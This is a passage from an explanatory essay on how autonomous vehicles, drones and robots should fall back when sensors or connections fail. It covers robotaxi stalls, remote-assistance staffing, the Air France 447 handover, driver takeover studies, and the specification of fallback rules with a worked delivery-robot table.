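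If the cloud explanation is right, the cars stopped because they lacked something they did not need for pulling over to the side of the road. The stranded man's account supports this. HK01 reports that his car eventually drove itself to the shoulder, so its sensors and steering seem to have worked by then, and perhaps throughout. In the Stanford article's terms, the shoulder was the expected condition, and the car failed to reach it for most of two hours.

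When a car loses its connection, nobody can help the passengers remotely or respond to the car's requests for guidance. That may justify ending the trip, but the car should drive to the next safe stopping place rather than stop in the middle lane. A draft Chinese national standard would require cars to handle a lost connection using their own systems, according to the 凤凰网 commentary.

### One cause, many cars

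A safety analysis of a single car can miss this kind of event almost completely. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, each driving 5,000 hours a year and stopping in a lane once every 1,000 hours. That makes 5,000 stops a year, or about one for every hour the fleet is on the road. If 20 recovery crews each need half an hour per car, they can clear 40 cars an hour and will rarely have a queue.

Adding one network failure a year that stops 100 cars at once raises the number of stops by only 2 per cent, so the average risk per car looks much the same. But after that failure the crews need two and a half hours to clear the roads, and longer if traffic jams caused by the stopped cars delay them. If the failures were independent, 100 cars would almost never stop together.

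Reports disagree about the size of the Wuhan fleet. 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) gives about 400 vehicles, while Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* gives more than 1,000. A hundred stopped cars could therefore be a quarter of the fleet or less than a tenth. Nobody has publicly explained why the other cars kept going.

Cars in a fleet share software, maps, phone networks and weather, so one problem can stop many of them at once. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. In December 2025, a power cut in the city stalled Waymo's cars. Pulling into a lay-by may be a good fallback for one car, but the lay-by may not hold twenty. Kröger and Brettin raise this problem for fleets but leave it open, since their analysis covers private cars.

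Engineers usually deal with shared causes of failure by making the backup different from the main system. Nuclear plants, for instance, use diesel generators of different designs so that one flaw can't disable them all. A robotaxi company can't easily run several kinds of driving software, but it can release updates to part of the fleet at a time. It can also make sure the fallback for a lost connection works without one.

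### Blocking ambulances and fire engines

Blocking a lane is most serious when an ambulance needs to get through. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) says that San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, a figure the fire department later raised to 74. No case definitively harmed anyone, but each one took time and attention away from an emergency.

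*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects 11 published reports of such problems from news stories, a legislative hearing and city filings. In one, a robotaxi in Austin stopped in the road and obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. In another, several cars pulled over in a storm and partly blocked a ramp. The paper classifies each problem as one of perception, planning, control or a combination, and concludes that today's systems lack ways to recognise people in authority and follow their instructions.

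Their evidence is weaker than the title suggests. In at least four of the 11 reports, the problem was that a car moved. One report describes a car that drove away from police officers, another a car that drove off briefly during a traffic stop, and a third describes cars that drove through emergency scenes. The fourth is about the Cruise crash. One of the remaining reports is about a delivery robot. The team also had to infer causes without the vehicles' data. They acknowledge that the sample is small and that companies and agencies report incidents inconsistently, so the reports show that these problems happen but not how often.

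They propose letting people on the scene influence what the car does. The car would recognise a police officer's gestures, understand spoken instructions such as "pull over at the curb", and accept guidance from remote staff. One gesture-recognition system they cite was right almost 97 per cent of the time and took about 0.6 seconds per decision, but only under controlled conditions and with a fixed set of gestures. They also want the car to estimate how likely the person gesturing is to have the authority to direct it, which matters because anyone can wave at a car.

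The ability to follow gestures would help a car that stops because it can't interpret its sensor input. It would help much less if the car stopped because its cameras had failed, since following a gesture takes more sensing than braking does.

### The case for stopping

Stopping remains the standard fallback partly because no other action so reliably reduces the energy a car could bring to a collision, whatever it has failed to detect. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 40 to 10 mph removes 94 per cent of it. A straight stop also needs little more than working brakes, so it remains possible after most failures, and it gives the system or a person time to work out what went wrong.

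The incidents are also a biased sample. A car that blocks a fire engine makes the news, but a car that stops instead of driving blindly into a junction doesn't, because nothing happens.

The argument for stopping is strongest on slow streets. Stopping removes the car's own kinetic energy but not that of the vehicle behind, which, if it fails to brake, would hit the car with 5.4 times as much energy at 70 mph as at 30 mph. Kröger and Brettin regard stopping in a lane as less critical in a town, where speeds are lower and drivers are used to stationary vehicles.

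### Machines that cannot simply stop

For some machines, stopping isn't a stable state. A two-legged robot falls over if its motors switch off, and a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air. A train can stop almost anywhere, but if it is on fire in a tunnel, the driver will usually try to reach a station or open air before stopping.

A multi-rotor drone can stop in mid-air by hovering, but hovering uses up the battery and takes continuous control. Designers usually program a drone to hover, land or return home if it loses its radio link or its satellite position.

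| Fallback | What it needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | A position estimate and battery power | Drifts with the wind, or runs out of power |
| Land | A height estimate and clear ground below | Comes down on water, a road or people |
| Return home | A position estimate, a correct home point, a clear route and enough power | Hits an obstacle, or never arrives |

Without a position estimate, a drone can keep itself level but can't detect that the wind is moving it. In a wind of 8 m/s, it could drift almost 500 metres in a minute. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch examined a December 2019 accident in Wallsend, north-east England, in which a survey drone with a satellite and compass error switched to a mode that needed manual control, drifted out of sight and hit the roof of a house.

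Landing needs less information, but the drone has little control over where it comes down. In January 2019, a Swiss Post drone carrying medical samples had an electrical fault involving its satellite positioning hardware. Its emergency system released a parachute as designed, and the drone came down in Lake Zurich. Nobody was hurt, but if the parachute had opened a few hundred metres away, the drone could have landed on a busy street.

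Returning home is the most useful fallback when an aircraft has lost only its link to its operators, but it can also fail in the most ways. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link over Maryland. A software fault kept it from following its return procedure, and it flew about 23 miles, entering restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control. Wind can also prevent a return. In a 10 m/s wind, a drone with an airspeed of 15 m/s covers 2 kilometres downwind in 80 seconds but needs 400 seconds to fly back.

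The best fallback for a drone depends on what it has lost. If it has lost only its link to the pilot, it can return home. If it has lost only its satellite position, the pilot can fly it by hand, provided the pilot notices in time. A jammer can cause it to lose both, and landing is then usually the least bad option because the alternatives need a position.

### Ranking the places to stop

The same reasoning suggests giving a car a ranked list of minimal risk conditions instead of just one. Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, argue that a system needs such a hierarchy to cope with different kinds of degradation. The Stanford article suggests stopping places for the list, from an active traffic lane through narrow and wide shoulders to a car park or the front of a hospital emergency department. The car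 takes the best option whose requirements it can confirm, and moves down the list if another failure rules that option out.

The length of the wait should affect the ranking. Suppose a car standing in a motorway lane has a 0.1 per cent chance per minute of a serious rear-end crash. Over 20 minutes, the risk is about 2 per cent, so moving to the shoulder is worthwhile only if the move has less than a 2 per cent chance of causing equally serious harm. Over two hours, the risk of staying rises to about 11 per cent, and even a badly impaired car might be safer creeping to the shoulder. But Kröger and Brettin note that moving late is also dangerous, because other drivers have come to expect the car to stay still.

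Some conditions should override the ranking. After a collision with a person, the car should stay where it is, even if the shoulder looks like a better place to stop. Cruise's car would have needed that override, and would have had to apply it whenever the type of collision was uncertain.

On some roads, every stopping option may be bad. On a long bridge without a shoulder, a car that loses its sensors halfway across can only stop in its lane. Kröger and Brettin suggest changing the operational design domain so that cars don't drive where they couldn't stop at an acceptable risk, even if they can handle the road in normal operation. Their work relies on structured expert judgement rather than measurement. They listed nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre and worked through five of them in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight people. Still, the suggestion follows from the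 purpose of a fallback, though it would close many bridges and tunnels to robotaxis.

A ranked list for a fleet also has to allow for several cars selecting the same place. If a network failure sends 20 cars to one lay-by, late arrivals need a second option within reach, and without a connection they may not detect that the lay-by is full until they get there.

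## What happens when the fallback is a person?

A robotaxi that finds its lay-by full can often contact a person for instructions. People can recognise things that software can't, but they must be paying attention and have enough information and time. Designers use three arrangements for human fallback, each based on different assumptions.

| Arrangement | Attention | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
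| Someone in the seat takes over at once (airline pilot, driver supervising Tesla's FSD) | The person is already following what the machine does | The instruments or the view make the problem clear | The person's own reaction time is short enough |
| Someone in the seat takes over after a few seconds' notice (level 3 car) | The person may be busy but responds to an alert | A few seconds are enough to understand the traffic | The system detects its limit early enough to give notice |
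| A remote assistant answers a question (robotaxi) | An assistant is free | The video and the question convey what matters | The vehicle can wait safely |

The first arrangement failed in Tempe because the operator was watching a video. It can also fail with an attentive driver if the alert comes too late, as in several of the Tesla crashes.

### Air France 447

Airline pilots are trained and have instruments in front of them, so they should be the best case for an immediate handover. *Accident on 1st June 2009 to the Airbus A330-203* (2012), the official report by France's air accident investigators, the BEA, describes a flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight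 computers switched to "alternate law", a simpler set of control rules that, unlike the normal rules, did not stop the pilots from raising the nose far enough to stall the aircraft.

The captain of Air France 447 had just left the cockpit, so the two copilots had to take over, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It fell into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes of leaving cruise flight, killing all 228 people on board (AeroSafety World, 2012).

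The probes recovered within about a minute. The procedure for unreliable airspeed is to set a known pitch and engine thrust and wait, but the BEA found that the crew never connected the lost readings with that procedure. They probably needed to do little more than hold the aircraft level.

A software default added to the confusion. The stall warning depended on the angle of attack, which the computers treated as invalid when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. Deep in the stall, the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the measured airspeed rose and the warning started again.

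On Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected because it lacked reliable speed data, so the pilots took over without that data and with less protection against mistakes. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* adds that the crew lacked training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. Airbus and Air France already knew that the speed probes could ice over and had begun to modify them, but not yet on this aircraft. Other crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and landed safely. The handover had worked often enough to seem adequate, even though it relied on a skill that pilots rarely practised.

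### How well drivers take over

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) is the largest recent study of handovers on real roads. It covers 364 drivers of cars that steer and brake themselves while the driver is meant to watch at all times. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 video clips of takeovers and analysed 6,206, leaving out those in which the driver only wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light.

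In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged, so had evidently noticed something. Even so, the danger often grew after the driver took control. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of these, the shortest time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the handover.

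Part of this is unavoidable, because a closing gap keeps shrinking until the brakes have slowed the car enough. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the gap shrinks by up to 6 metres in those 1.2 seconds. A system therefore can't treat the danger as over once a person has control. The figures don't show that the drivers reacted badly or would have done better without automation. The data also contain only takeovers, so they leave out drivers who should have intervened and didn't.

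Researchers usually use simulators to study the second arrangement, in which the driver gets some notice. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), participants at Delft University of Technology rode along a simulated motorway at 100 km/h while doing a demanding memory task. Each took over nine times, with each request coming 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. Afterwards, they rated how much more or less time they would have liked, on a scale from −10 to +10 seconds. The short wait is a limitation, because someone who expects a request within a minute is probably more prepared to take over than someone who has been reading for an hour.

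Another simulator study, *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), combined three traffic densities with three distracting tasks to measure how a driver's awareness of the situation and spare mental capacity affect the quality of a takeover. Quality has to be measured separately from speed, because a driver who grabs the wheel in one second and swerves into the next lane has a better takeover time than one who looks first.

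*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Wang and Zhou, 2025), a review, classes a takeover as highly urgent if the driver has 8 seconds or less before a collision, and as low in urgency if there are at least 15 seconds or no foreseeable collision. It finds that takeover times vary strongly with the driver and the situation. In a simulator study cited in the review (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. At 100 km/h, a car would travel between 53 and 714 metres in that time.

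Drivers tend to respond faster in an emergency, so 25.7 seconds does not predict how long they would take in one. But response times vary so widely that the average is a poor basis for a design. If a car gives 10 seconds' notice and one driver in 50 needs longer, the car needs another fallback for that driver, usually one of the stopping manoeuvres.

Giving 10 seconds' notice at 100 km/h also means detecting the limit 278 metres in advance, which isn't possible when a lidar fails suddenly. The car then has to keep itself safe until the driver is ready.

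### Asking someone who isn't there

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that remote assistants, by contrast, answer specific requests from a car, whose software can use or reject the answer. They don't watch particular cars or drive them. Motional (2026), another robotaxi developer, describes a car that stops at an unusual pickup area and sends the assistant a proposed plan. The assistant approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blockage.

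Remote assistance avoids the worst problem of the other two arrangements, because nobody has to take control of a moving vehicle within seconds. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car hit a pupil, who reported minor injuries, and stopped in its lane. A remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb (NTSB). By contrast, a Cruise car in San Francisco pulled over by itself and dragged a woman underneath it.

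But the arrangement depends on an assistant being free and the car waiting somewhere safe for everyone else.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a human assistant and waits for the answer before going. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion.

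Waymo (2026) later gave California's Public Utilities Commission a timeline. Signals began to fail around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars were in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. The total of 1,593 includes stops caused by ordinary traffic, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals.

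*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The same event overloaded Waymo's hotline, which was a second human fallback. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

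Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and says they worked during smaller outages. Since December it has made several changes:

- Staff can mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there have more context and send fewer requests about dark signals.
- A sudden rise in such requests triggers an internal alert, so that staff can respond sooner.
- The company has revised how its operations team responds to power cuts and improved staffing for major incidents, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

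The first change probably matters most because it reduces demand for assistants. It also removes a human check at junctions where traffic is disorderly, but that seems reasonable if the cars did handle most of the 7,000 signals well without help.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction is useful, but the cars' software created the requests, so the number of staff Waymo needed depended on when the cars were designed to ask for help. Waymo called the circumstances a novel challenge, but the head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre told Axios (2025) that "California loses power all the time". Waymo also had an earlier warning on 8 June 2025, when, according to SFMTA, dispatchers made five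 calls to the hotline during another city emergency, lasting 38 minutes in total, without an effective response.

### Why the queue grew so quickly

A small shortage of assistants can strand many cars. Suppose cars send 20 requests a minute and each takes 30 seconds to answer. Each assistant can answer two a minute, so 10 are needed to keep up. If only eight are on duty, they answer 16 requests a minute, and the queue grows by four a minute. After half an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait seven and a half minutes.

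The queue also outlasts the surge. If requests then fall by half, to 10 a minute, the eight assistants shorten the queue by six requests a minute and need another 20 minutes to clear it. In San Francisco, reports of stalled cars were most frequent between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. A lingering queue may explain this, but so may heavy traffic and the work of recalling the fleet.

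Even 10 assistants would not be enough, because requests don't arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and the answering times vary widely around 30 seconds, standard queueing theory shows that the average wait keeps growing with 10 assistants, but is about 20 seconds with 11 and 7 seconds with 12.

Congestion makes the assistants' work slower and harder to coordinate. If a crowded junction takes 45 seconds to assess instead of 30, the same 20 requests need 15 assistants. Stanford CIS points out that stalled cars can also block one another, so staff may have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if each request concerns only one car and goes to whichever assistant is free.

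### What companies have disclosed

In February 2026, Waymo reported that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. If each request took 30 seconds, the assistants could answer 140 a minute, or one from each car every 21 minutes. That may be enough on a normal day, but if 829 cars each sent a request every five minutes, the total would be 166 a minute, more than all the assistants on duty could answer.

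US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff, and none disclosed how often these people help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from his office. Motional did disclose that the share of its remote interactions involving unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 per cent in 2022 to about 6 per cent, but this doesn't show whether the total number of interactions fell. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, argued that such figures aren't comparable between companies and could mislead. That is a fair objection to ranking companies, but regulators could still use one company's figures to check its staffing.

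The companies were more open about network delay:

| Company | One-way delay between vehicle and assistant |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Waymo | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not disclosed |

Markey's office regards these differences in latency as a serious risk, and they would be for remote driving. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, and at that speed it moves 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. A tenth of a second hardly matters when a stationary car is waiting for guidance. The delay that blocked streets in San Francisco was the wait before a person began to help. Markey had also asked how long that wait is, but the companies' published figures don't include it.

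Critics also object that half of Waymo's assistants work abroad and need only a local driving licence. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) names two centres in the Philippines. KQED reports that Waymo's director of product management told San Francisco's supervisors that location made no difference during the power cut. He is probably right about that evening, since the problem was the number of requests. Knowing local traffic rules could still matter for other questions.

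Tired assistants are another concern. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, gives its assistants 12-hour shifts with breaks. May Mobility's assistants work for under eight hours and take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

The operators mainly argue that safety doesn't depend on the assistants. If nobody answers, Aurora's lorry carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. This argument is much weaker for a car that waits for an answer at a junction and blocks an ambulance.

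### The wrong answer about a school bus

The companies also told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, followed such advice on 12 January 2026. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how the car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

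Markey's office asked whether the assistant had a US licence and whether a slow connection had contributed. Neither seems a likely explanation. The assistant was in Michigan, not overseas. The stop arms were still out when the car moved off, so a picture a fraction of a second old would also have shown them out. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

One assistant's answer may not be enough to make it safe for the car to drive on. Suppose the car's software estimates a 90 per cent probability that the signals are active, and assistants answer such questions wrongly 2 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a "No" changes the odds from 9 to 1 in favour to about 0.18 to 1, which still leaves a 16 per cent chance that children are crossing or boarding, far too high to drive on. A second assistant's "No" would cut it to about 0.4 per cent if the two assistants' errors were independent, but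 they might not be, because both assistants might be looking at the same unclear image.

The car could also have waited until the bus left or its stop arms folded in. A bus usually moves on within a minute or two, so the delay would probably have been short. But a traffic signal can stay dark all night, so a car waiting there for an answer needs a time limit and somewhere else to go.

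## How is a safe fallback specified?

Engineers must specify a fallback before the machine needs it, including details such as how long a car may wait at a dark traffic signal. They first write down the conditions in which the machine will operate. For each sensor, they list how its input can be unrecognised, missing, degraded, stale or contradictory, and what harm each state could cause. They then give each state a default category, an action, a time limit and a condition for returning to normal.

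*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) works through an example of a car that steers itself on motorways while the driver supervises. The hazard is that the software locates the car on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby, and offers to steer where it shouldn't. The paper derives nine requirements from this hazard. For instance, if a sensor provides no valid data for more than 200 milliseconds, the software must change how much weight it gives each sensor. If its confidence then stays below 0.75 for over 100 milliseconds, the car must limit its speed and alert the driver.

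The values are illustrative, but a tester can check whether a car meets them, unlike an instruction to drive carefully when the sensors are poor.

Another of the nine requirements is that the car must slow to 10 km/h or less if its estimated position drifts more than 3 metres from the map within 30 seconds. On a motorway, driving that slowly is almost the same as stopping in a live lane. The rule deals with the original hazard but creates a new one, so engineers need to trace the consequences of each action as well as each input state.

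### Finding what can go wrong

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component can fail and work out how each failure would affect the whole machine. A lidar might send nothing, send data late, repeat an old scan or lose part of its view. Traditionally, engineers score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores. A common nuisance can then rank above a rare, easily detected failure that could kill someone, for example with a score of 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 against 10 × 2 × 2 = 40. The handbook that much of the car industry has used since 2019 replaces the product with priority levels that put severity first.

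FMEA is weaker at finding problems in a lidar that works as designed. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such problems by requiring an analysis of triggering conditions. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes these as conditions in a driving scenario that set off a system reaction and may lead to a hazard. For a delivery robot, one such condition might be wet black paving that reflects the laser away. The standard divides the analysis into planning algorithms, sensors and actuators, and foreseeable misuse.

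*Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) applies an earlier version of the standard to a generic motorway system. It identifies four hazards, including leaving the lane and stopping a lane change halfway, and lists possible triggers for the camera, the radar, the maps, each main algorithm and the driver. It is hard to know when such a list is complete. According to *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* (Wan, 2025), no mature method exists for finding triggering conditions systematically.

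System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from commands instead of parts. Engineers ask how giving a command, or failing to give it, could cause harm. If the delivery robot's lidar goes silent, the command to brake can be unsafe in four ways:

- The robot doesn't brake, and hits a pedestrian.
- It brakes in the middle of a crossing, in front of a turning car.
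- It brakes too late.
- It releases the brakes too early, when the first new scan arrives but most of its map is still out of date.

The engineers then look for causes. The planner might receive an empty list of obstacles with no warning that the lidar has failed, or the lidar's driver software might resend the last scan with a new time stamp. An FMEA could easily have produced only the entry "lidar silent: stop". With STPA, the engineers also find that stopping is wrong on a crossing and that the robot needs a rule for setting off again.

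The time limit follows from the robot's speed and brakes. Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 m/s and can brake at 1.5 m/s². Its last scan showed 3 metres of clear pavement, and a pedestrian just beyond that is walking towards it at 1.5 m/s. If braking begins *t* seconds after the scan, the robot covers 1.5*t* + 0.75 metres before it stops, and the pedestrian covers 1.5(*t* + 1). To avoid a collision, these distances must total no more than 3 metres, so *t* can be at most 0.25 seconds. If the brakes take 0.05 seconds to respond, a lidar scan has to expire after 0.2 seconds.

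### A fallback table for a delivery robot

Suppose the robot works on pavements and marked crossings in a mapped district, by day or under street lights, in dry weather or light rain. It has a camera, a lidar and a satellite positioning receiver, and it can call remote staff. Its specification might contain these rules, with values chosen for illustration:

| Input state | Default category | Action | Time limit | Return to normal |
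|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised: an object fits no class | Obstacle that may move | Slow to 0.5 m/s and pass at least 1 m away, or stop if there is no room | Call staff after 20 s at a standstill | Object out of the robot's path for 2 s |
| Missing: no lidar scan for 0.2 s | Unknown ground | Stop; on a crossing, continue to the far kerb at 1 m/s using the camera | Call staff after 10 s | Valid scans for 5 s and a fresh map of the surroundings |
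| Missing: no satellite position for 2 s | Position uncertain | Estimate position from the wheels and lidar; start no crossing | Stop and call staff after 60 s, or sooner if the estimated error reaches 1 m | New positions consistent with one another and with the lidar map for 10 s |
| Degraded: camera clarity score below 0.4 | Ground beyond the visible range is unknown | Slow to 0.7 m/s; start no crossing | Call staff after 5 min | Score above 0.6 for 5 s |
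| Stale: camera repeats one frame for 0.3 s | Camera view unknown | Discard the frame, slow to 0.7 m/s, restart the camera | Stop and call staff after 30 s | New frames for 10 s |
| Contradictory: camera detects a dark patch, lidar detects flat ground | Possible hole | Stop 1 m short and look from another angle | Call staff after 15 s | Both sensors agree from the new position |

The rule for returning to satellite positioning deliberately doesn't compare new positions with the robot's own estimate. If that estimate had drifted, the robot would reject correct positions, much as the Hakuto-R lander rejected correct altitudes.

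Every row ends with a call to staff, which is a weakness because a rain shower could degrade every camera in the district at once, and all the robots would call staff at the same time five minutes later. The robots could avoid this by waiting in a safe place on the pavement until the rain passes, and calling only if they can't find such a place.

The choice of fallback also affects what hardware the robot needs. If the robot always stopped when it lost its lidar, it would need little more than working brakes. To finish a crossing, it also needs a camera view that covers cars approaching from either side. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) describes a design method that accounts for this. For each fault, engineers choose whether the vehicle must continue in a degraded mode or only come to a stop, and the method then checks whether enough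 sensing remains, overall and in each direction. Ferreira and Fallahi tested it on an invented vehicle, so the results illustrate the method but don't validate a real design.

An earlier industry document, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), also matches conditions to actions. It accepts stopping in the vehicle's path when many sensors conflict, when an insect swarm blinds several of them, or when the road floods. But it sets no time limits and doesn't specify when a car should abandon an attempt to park and stop where it is.

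### Why the robot needs two thresholds

The robot slows when the camera's clarity score falls below 0.4 and returns to normal only after the score has been above 0.6 for five seconds. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis. Without it, the robot could switch rapidly between modes.

Suppose the true clarity is exactly 0.4 and the software takes ten readings a second, each with an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. With a single threshold at 0.4 and no timer, half the readings would fall on each side and the robot would change mode about five times a second. With the return threshold at 0.6, four standard deviations higher, a random error would end the degraded mode only about once an hour. Requiring readings to stay above that threshold for five seconds makes such an error extremely unlikely to end the degraded mode.

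Flicker can also occur without random errors, because slowing down changes the measurement. A camera on a slower robot produces less motion blur, so the score might rise from 0.38 to 0.48. With one threshold, the robot would then speed up, blur the image and slow down again. The gap between the thresholds therefore has to exceed the improvement from slowing down, with some allowance for noise. But a wider gap keeps the robot slow for longer after conditions have improved enough for normal driving.

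The 0.75 rule that Abbaspour and colleagues propose has an entry threshold but no exit threshold. If a programmer used 0.75 for both, a car near that value could repeatedly change speed and alert its driver. False alarms are another reason to require a short delay before a fallback starts. Hanselaar and colleagues point out that an unnecessary switch to harsh emergency braking makes a vehicle less safe as well as less useful. The delay must be short enough for the robot to stop within the available distance, so it can wait half a second when a camera is blurred but not when the lidar has stopped sending data.

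### Keeping "unknown" in the data

These rules work only if the planner receives a signal when a reading is missing. Open Robotics' *Informational Distance Measurements*, a convention for robot software, reserves three special values for distance sensors. Minus infinity means an object is too close to measure, plus infinity means no echo returned, and NaN ("not a number") means the reading is invalid.

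A missing reading marked with an explicit value such as NaN ("not a number") still needs careful handling. In standard computer arithmetic, checking whether NaN is less than or greater than a number always returns "false". A robot that stops only when the distance is less than 0.5 metres therefore keeps driving when the distance is NaN, while one that drives only when the distance is greater than 0.5 metres stops. The second rule is safer, although the two are equivalent for almost every valid reading.

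Converting between formats can also discard the uncertainty. A filter in the ROS documentation converts readings below a laser's minimum range to "too close" and readings above its maximum to "no return". The programmer acknowledges in the comments that either kind of reading could instead be invalid, but the filter's output doesn't mark them as possibly invalid.

Campus Rover's lab notebook *costmap-clearing-part-2* describes a riskier substitution. The robot's depth camera returned NaN when an object was more than 10 metres away, too close to measure, or made of a material that didn't reflect the laser. Because these readings kept old obstacles on the map, the writer replaced every NaN with 9.9 metres. This cleared the old obstacles, but an object right in front of the camera could then appear as almost 10 metres of open space. A safer filter would convert only readings that another signal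 confirmed were too far away, and leave the rest as NaN.

When software fills in a missing reading, it should mark the value as a substitute and count how often this happens. Each reading also needs a time stamp and an expiry time. The stamp has to record when the sensor took the reading, because a program that stamps a reading when forwarding it can make an old scan look new. The computers' clocks also have to match. If they differ by 0.3 seconds, the robot could reject every fresh lidar scan or accept expired ones. Suitable expiry times range from 0.2 seconds for the robot's lidar to 24 hours for the motorway map in Abbaspour and colleagues' example.

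### Stop, recover, replan, call a human

In Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, fallbacks form an ordered sequence. The robot's software proposes up to 16 possible movements, and a learned model ranks them by expected progress and risk. A separate set of fixed checks, called a shield, rejects any movement that would break limits on collisions, stability or stopping distance. If the shield rejects them all, the robot has four fallbacks:

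1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance.
2. Recover, by reversing to the last state in which the shield accepted at least one movement.
3. Replan, by considering more movements over a shorter period.
4. Call a human to operate the robot remotely.

The paper describes trying these steps in order until one succeeds. Taken literally, this would end the sequence at the first step, because the paper assumes that the robot can always stop. Success presumably means that the robot has an acceptable movement again. An engineer using the sequence should define success explicitly and set a time limit for each step. Recovery also needs a fresh check behind the robot, because someone may have stepped into the space it just left.

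Zhong and colleagues argue that developers should report how often a robot reaches each step alongside its collision rate, since a robot that stops constantly may be safe but isn't useful. They ran 600 simulated episodes of each configuration on a set of robot-arm tasks:

| Configuration | Tasks completed | Episodes with a collision | Episodes with a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking or shield | 54% | 18% | 0% |
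| Ranking only | 59% | 9% | 0% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% | 11% |
| Shield with movements chosen at random | 31% | 7% | 12% |
| Ranking and shield | 62% | 3% | 8% |

The robot had fewer collisions when it chose movements at random behind a shield than when it ranked them without one, but it completed only about half as many tasks, so collisions alone are a misleading measure. The fallback rate can also mislead on its own. The first two configurations never used a fallback because they had no shield to trigger one, and they had the most collisions.

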